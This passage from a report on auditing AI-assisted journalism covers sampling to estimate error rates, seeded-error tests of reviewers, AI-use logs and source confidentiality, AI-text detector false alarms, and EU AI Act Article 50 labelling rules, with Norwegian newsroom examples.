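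More than a quarter of the posts had false quotes, but she would still have missed all of those posts about 17% of the time. Checking ten posts would have reduced that risk to about 2%.

Rarer errors take much larger samples. If a share $p$ of a newsroom's items is faulty, the chance that $n$ random items are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule for the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

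$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An editor who finds no errors in 60 random items can rule out an error rate much above 5%, but not a rate of 5%. If her newsroom publishes 800 AI-assisted items a month, a 5% rate would mean 40 items with errors. To lower the limit to 1%, she would need to check about 300 items and find no errors, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes per item.

In the earlier example, the newsroom with the new tool published 800 items, ten of them faulty. A random sample of 60 items would include none of the faulty ones almost half the time.

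She could spread the work by checking 25 items a month and adding up the results over a year, as long as the tool and the way staff use it stay much the same. She could also check only quotations and claims about what people plan to do, which cause the most harm when they are wrong. Either way, she should choose the articles at random. If she picks the ones that look suspicious, she may find more errors in the same time, but she can't use them to estimate how common errors are.

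NRC's investigation began with a suspicion about certain quotes but went on to cover every post, so 15 out of 53 is a sound figure for that newsletter. It isn't an estimate for other writers at Mediahuis.

### Planting errors in ordinary copy

A seeded-error test measures what reviewers catch by planting known errors in copy. To test ordinary review, a newsroom could do the following:

1. Tell the staff, and their union if they have one, that tests will take place over the next three months, but not on which days.
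2. Take real AI drafts with their sources and plant one error in each, of a kind the tool has made before. An organiser might change "may have to close" to "will close", or delete "according to the developer".
3. Block these drafts from publication in the content management system, and give a second person a list of them.
4. Send the drafts for review in the usual way. Record whether the reviewer catches the planted error and whether she changes anything that was correct.
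5. Tell her as soon as she finishes, and restore the correct text.

The publication block is essential, because a newsroom that accidentally printed a planted quote would itself have fabricated it.

Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, or 65%. With only 40 errors, chance could easily move the result by 15 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 80%.

The editor can use this rate to estimate how many real errors got into print. If reviewers caught $k$ real errors over the same period and their catch rate is $d$, the number they missed is about

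$$k \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

If the reviewers caught 13 errors, they probably missed about seven. At a catch rate of 50% they would have missed 13, and at 80% about three. The estimate is rough, but the editor couldn't have made it from the number of catches alone, because 13 catches might mean that her reviewers are careful or that the tool is bad.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the tool's usual fault is a missing attribution but the planted errors are absurd quotes, the catch rate will overstate how many real errors reviewers find. Reviewers who know about the tests may also work more carefully. That improves the copy, but the result will overstate how well they reviewed before the tests began.

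### Regular tests and patterns across thousands of texts

Factchequeado evaluates its chatbot, Chat Migrante, every two weeks and also uses automated tests agreed with the supplier, Botalite, the technology arm of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita. The Reuters Institute reports that Factchequeado chose Botalite partly because European data protection standards would apply. Data protection is a sensible concern if users may ask about their own immigration status.

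Automated tests and staff tests can complement each other. An automated test can put the same 200 questions to the chatbot after every update and show which answers have changed. Staff can ask about things missing from that list, such as a rule that changed last week. But if an official page changes the day after an evaluation, the chatbot could give wrong answers for almost two weeks. A newsroom with a similar service should also test it whenever an important source changes.

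Some faults show up only across many answers. James Fletcher of the BBC gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. Nobody can tell from one text, he says, but "if you look at 10,000 pieces of text, you can". Suppose human translators would use "he" in half of a set of sentences about doctors, and the tool uses it in 55%. Chance alone can easily move the share by ten percentage points in 100 sentences, but by only about one point in 10,000, so the difference is strong evidence of bias only in the larger sample.

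The same method could reveal loaded wording that an editor might reasonably accept in a single article, such as a statement that a councillor "admitted" something. If a tool used "admitted" twice as often for one party's councillors as for another's over a year, the editor would have a reason to investigate, though the difference may reflect what the councillors actually said. Kasper Lindskow, who leads AI work at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, argues that people should look for patterns across a tool's output as well as check single items.

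### What to log

To find out whether staff followed the rules, an auditor needs some record of what they did. A log for one use of AI on the swimming pool story needs only five fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | ChatGPT, with the model and the time of its last edit, 2.10pm |
| Task | Summarise the council meeting |
| Source | Council recording, file 0412 |
| Reviewer | Reporter B, finished at 3.40pm |
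| Changes | "Will close" became "may have to close"; added the county grant |

The source field has to name the original recording or document. To fill it in truthfully, Vandermeersch would have had to write "AI summary" or open the report. The two times matter because an AI tool can change a quote after an editor has checked it, as Rosenbaum says happened to his book. Software can fill in the tool and the times, so the reporter only has to type a line or two. If the form takes ten minutes, people will fill it in carelessly or not at all.

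The changes reviewers make to AI drafts are useful to whoever tests the tools. If reviewers restored a missing attribution in 15 of the last 50 summaries, the tester knows to check attribution next. The changes are less useful for judging reviewers, since one who never changes anything may be careless or may have had good drafts.

Reporters won't enter something in the log if they don't think of it as using AI. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica said he pasted a blog post into ChatGPT to find out why another tool had refused to process it. He might not have logged that as work on the story.

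A log also lets managers monitor how often each reporter uses AI, how quickly she reviews its output and how many mistakes colleagues find in her copy. McClatchy already counts AI use in performance reviews. If an employer did the same with logged errors, reporters would have a good reason to stop recording them. A newsroom could give managers only team totals, delete individual entries after six months, and let the standards lead open a named entry only after a serious complaint. The log can't be completely anonymous, because someone must be able to trace a false quote to the check that failed.

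A log of AI use can put confidential sources at risk. An entry such as "transcribed interview with the council's finance officer" could expose a whistleblower to anyone who hacks the system or obtains the log through a court. A log of complete prompts would be worse, because reporters sometimes paste their notes into them. The log should therefore leave out prompts and identify the material by a file number that only the reporter and her editor can interpret. For the most sensitive stories, the newsroom may be better off not using AI. Having no log doesn't protect sources either. Báez warns that journalists who use free personal AI tools could accidentally make sensitive information public.

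### Scanning articles for AI text

Outsiders can't see a newsroom's logs, so they sometimes scan its articles with AI detectors instead. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scanned more than 40,000 articles from early 2020 to November 2024. One set contained opinion articles from 25 news organisations, including national, local and college papers, and a second came from local newspapers, radio and television.

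They first tested several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. People had written all of these, so every flag was a false alarm. The researchers kept three of the detectors:

| Detector | Human articles classified correctly | False alarms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.96% | 4 |
| GPTZero | 99.88% | 12 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.03% | 297 |

An article counted as fully AI-generated only if at least two of the three checks flagged it. By that measure, the share of opinion articles that were AI-generated in 2023 and 2024 was about ten times as high as in the previous three years at local papers, and nearly nine times as high at college papers. The rise at major news organisations was smaller.

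The increase is believable, but the multiples are hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so most of the flags from earlier years were probably false alarms. A tenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 10%. Some flagged items from radio and broadcast outlets were weather forecasts or subscription advertisements that software had probably produced from templates. Ansari and colleagues don't report how often the detectors miss AI text. They left out articles of under 150 words and didn't count partly AI-written ones, so the real share could be much higher than they found.

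How to interpret newer scans depends just as heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. In Albergotti's 2026 scan of 310 guest columns, the detector Pangram labelled ten as at least 80% AI. If people had written all 310, a detector with Fast-DetectGPT's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about nine columns, and one with GPTZero's rate would flag fewer than one. If Pangram is as accurate as its maker claims, nearly all ten contributors did use AI.

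Even a perfect detector would not measure over-reliance. If a reporter uses AI to draft an item about a pool's new opening hours and checks every hour against the council's notice, a detector will flag the item although she did nothing wrong. Vandermeersch hasn't said whether AI wrote any of his articles, but if he wrote them himself from AI summaries, a detector could classify them as human writing despite their false quotes. The 2026 audit of American newspapers was more useful here because its researchers looked for hallucinated claims as well as AI text.

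A newsroom that bans AI drafting can use an AI-detection scan to decide whose work to look at. The editor should then ask for the writer's notes and earlier drafts, because a flag alone isn't enough to accuse anyone.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure must be clear and appear no later than when a reader first sees the text. The European Commission says this duty falls on the publisher rather than the individual journalist, even if the publisher uses freelancers.

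The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in its guidelines on Article 50, to include politics, public services, health and consumer safety. One of its examples is an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision, so a summary of the swimming pool story would count. The disclosure rule for text doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, because nobody has published it. Nobody can review these private answers in advance, though Article 50 has separate rules about telling people that they are dealing with AI.

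The publisher doesn't have to disclose anything if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The guidelines set a fairly high standard for the first condition. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. A spelling check, an automated review, a cursory approval or simply having a policy isn't enough. If an AI tool makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

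If the source-checker compares the AI-drafted pool story with the recording and the editor approves it, the paper can publish the story without a label. If the editor then asks a chatbot to cut 200 words, someone has to review the shorter version, or the paper has to label it.

The guidelines were still legally provisional in July 2026. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved their content but explained that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Article 50 itself has applied since 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Makers of existing AI systems have until 2 December to comply with the machine-readable marking requirement, which is separate from the publisher's duty.

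### What a publisher has to prove

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, explains how organisations can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and it adds no duties beyond those in the Act. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that both the Commission and the European AI Board accept the Code as a suitable means of showing compliance.

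Established news publishers have to do very little under the Code. Those already subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation can use their existing review procedures to claim the exemption. Other signatories need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes their review procedures and staff, and they must publish contact details. None of them has to document the review of each text. The Code also states that nothing in it affects the protection of journalists' sources.

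A newspaper therefore has to check the facts of the pool story to claim the exemption, but the Code doesn't require it to keep a record of the check. This protects confidential sources and spares small newsrooms a lot of paperwork. It also makes the fact-checking requirement hard to enforce, because an unlabelled article looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in working groups on the Code, told the Reuters Institute that she is sceptical about how the exemption will work in practice.

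A publisher that keeps the five-field log could show a regulator who made each check, what source they used, and whether an AI tool changed the text afterwards. The log wouldn't prove that the check was good.

The Code states that disclosure is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Its standard label is the letters "AI", which publishers can place near the headline, and an optional version adds "generated" or "modified". An AI summary that nobody has read could carry the same label as one that lost its exemption only because of a late AI edit.

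### Why Norwegian newsrooms labelled less

In January 2025, all four news organisations that Reisjå and Løvlie studied had policies requiring clear labels on content made with the help of AI. By the autumn, labelling had become less clear and less consistent. VG had replaced its rule that AI-generated content "must be labelled clearly" with one requiring clear information about how it uses AI in its journalism. Dagbladet had dropped its labels. Its AI manager said that AI was now part of many stages of writing and that readers probably expected it in most cases.

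Both newspapers put a link to general information about their use of AI at the bottom of every article. NRK and TV2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them. None of the four election quizzes had an AI label, though most of the journalists who made them had used AI extensively.

Newsrooms also have a commercial reason to avoid labels. NRK's AI manager said that readers tended to become sceptical of content when they learned that AI was involved, and he was unsure what to do about it. The Dagbladet journalist compared AI to Google or the telephone, which nobody discloses using. The comparison works for finding a passage in a party programme, but is weaker for his use of AI to place the parties on a scale, because AI, unlike a telephone, suggests where a party belongs. The TV2 intern thought she could have been more open, and that clearer labels would strengthen trust in the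 long run.

Norway isn't a member of the EU, and these changes came before Article 50 applied. The EU rule might not have required a label on the quizzes anyway. TV2 did review its quiz, and the economics journalist caught the phrase "working capital". The intern, who admitted she wasn't very good at economic policy, might not have had the "relevant knowledge" that the guidelines require of a reviewer, but her colleague did. The quiz still had four or five errors, so a text can plausibly qualify for the labelling exemption and still contain mistakes.

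A publisher in the EU can omit the label because someone has checked the text, whereas Dagbladet omitted it because AI had become too common to mention. That reason would apply equally to an article nobody had checked, and a link that appears under every article doesn't help readers tell which articles were checked.
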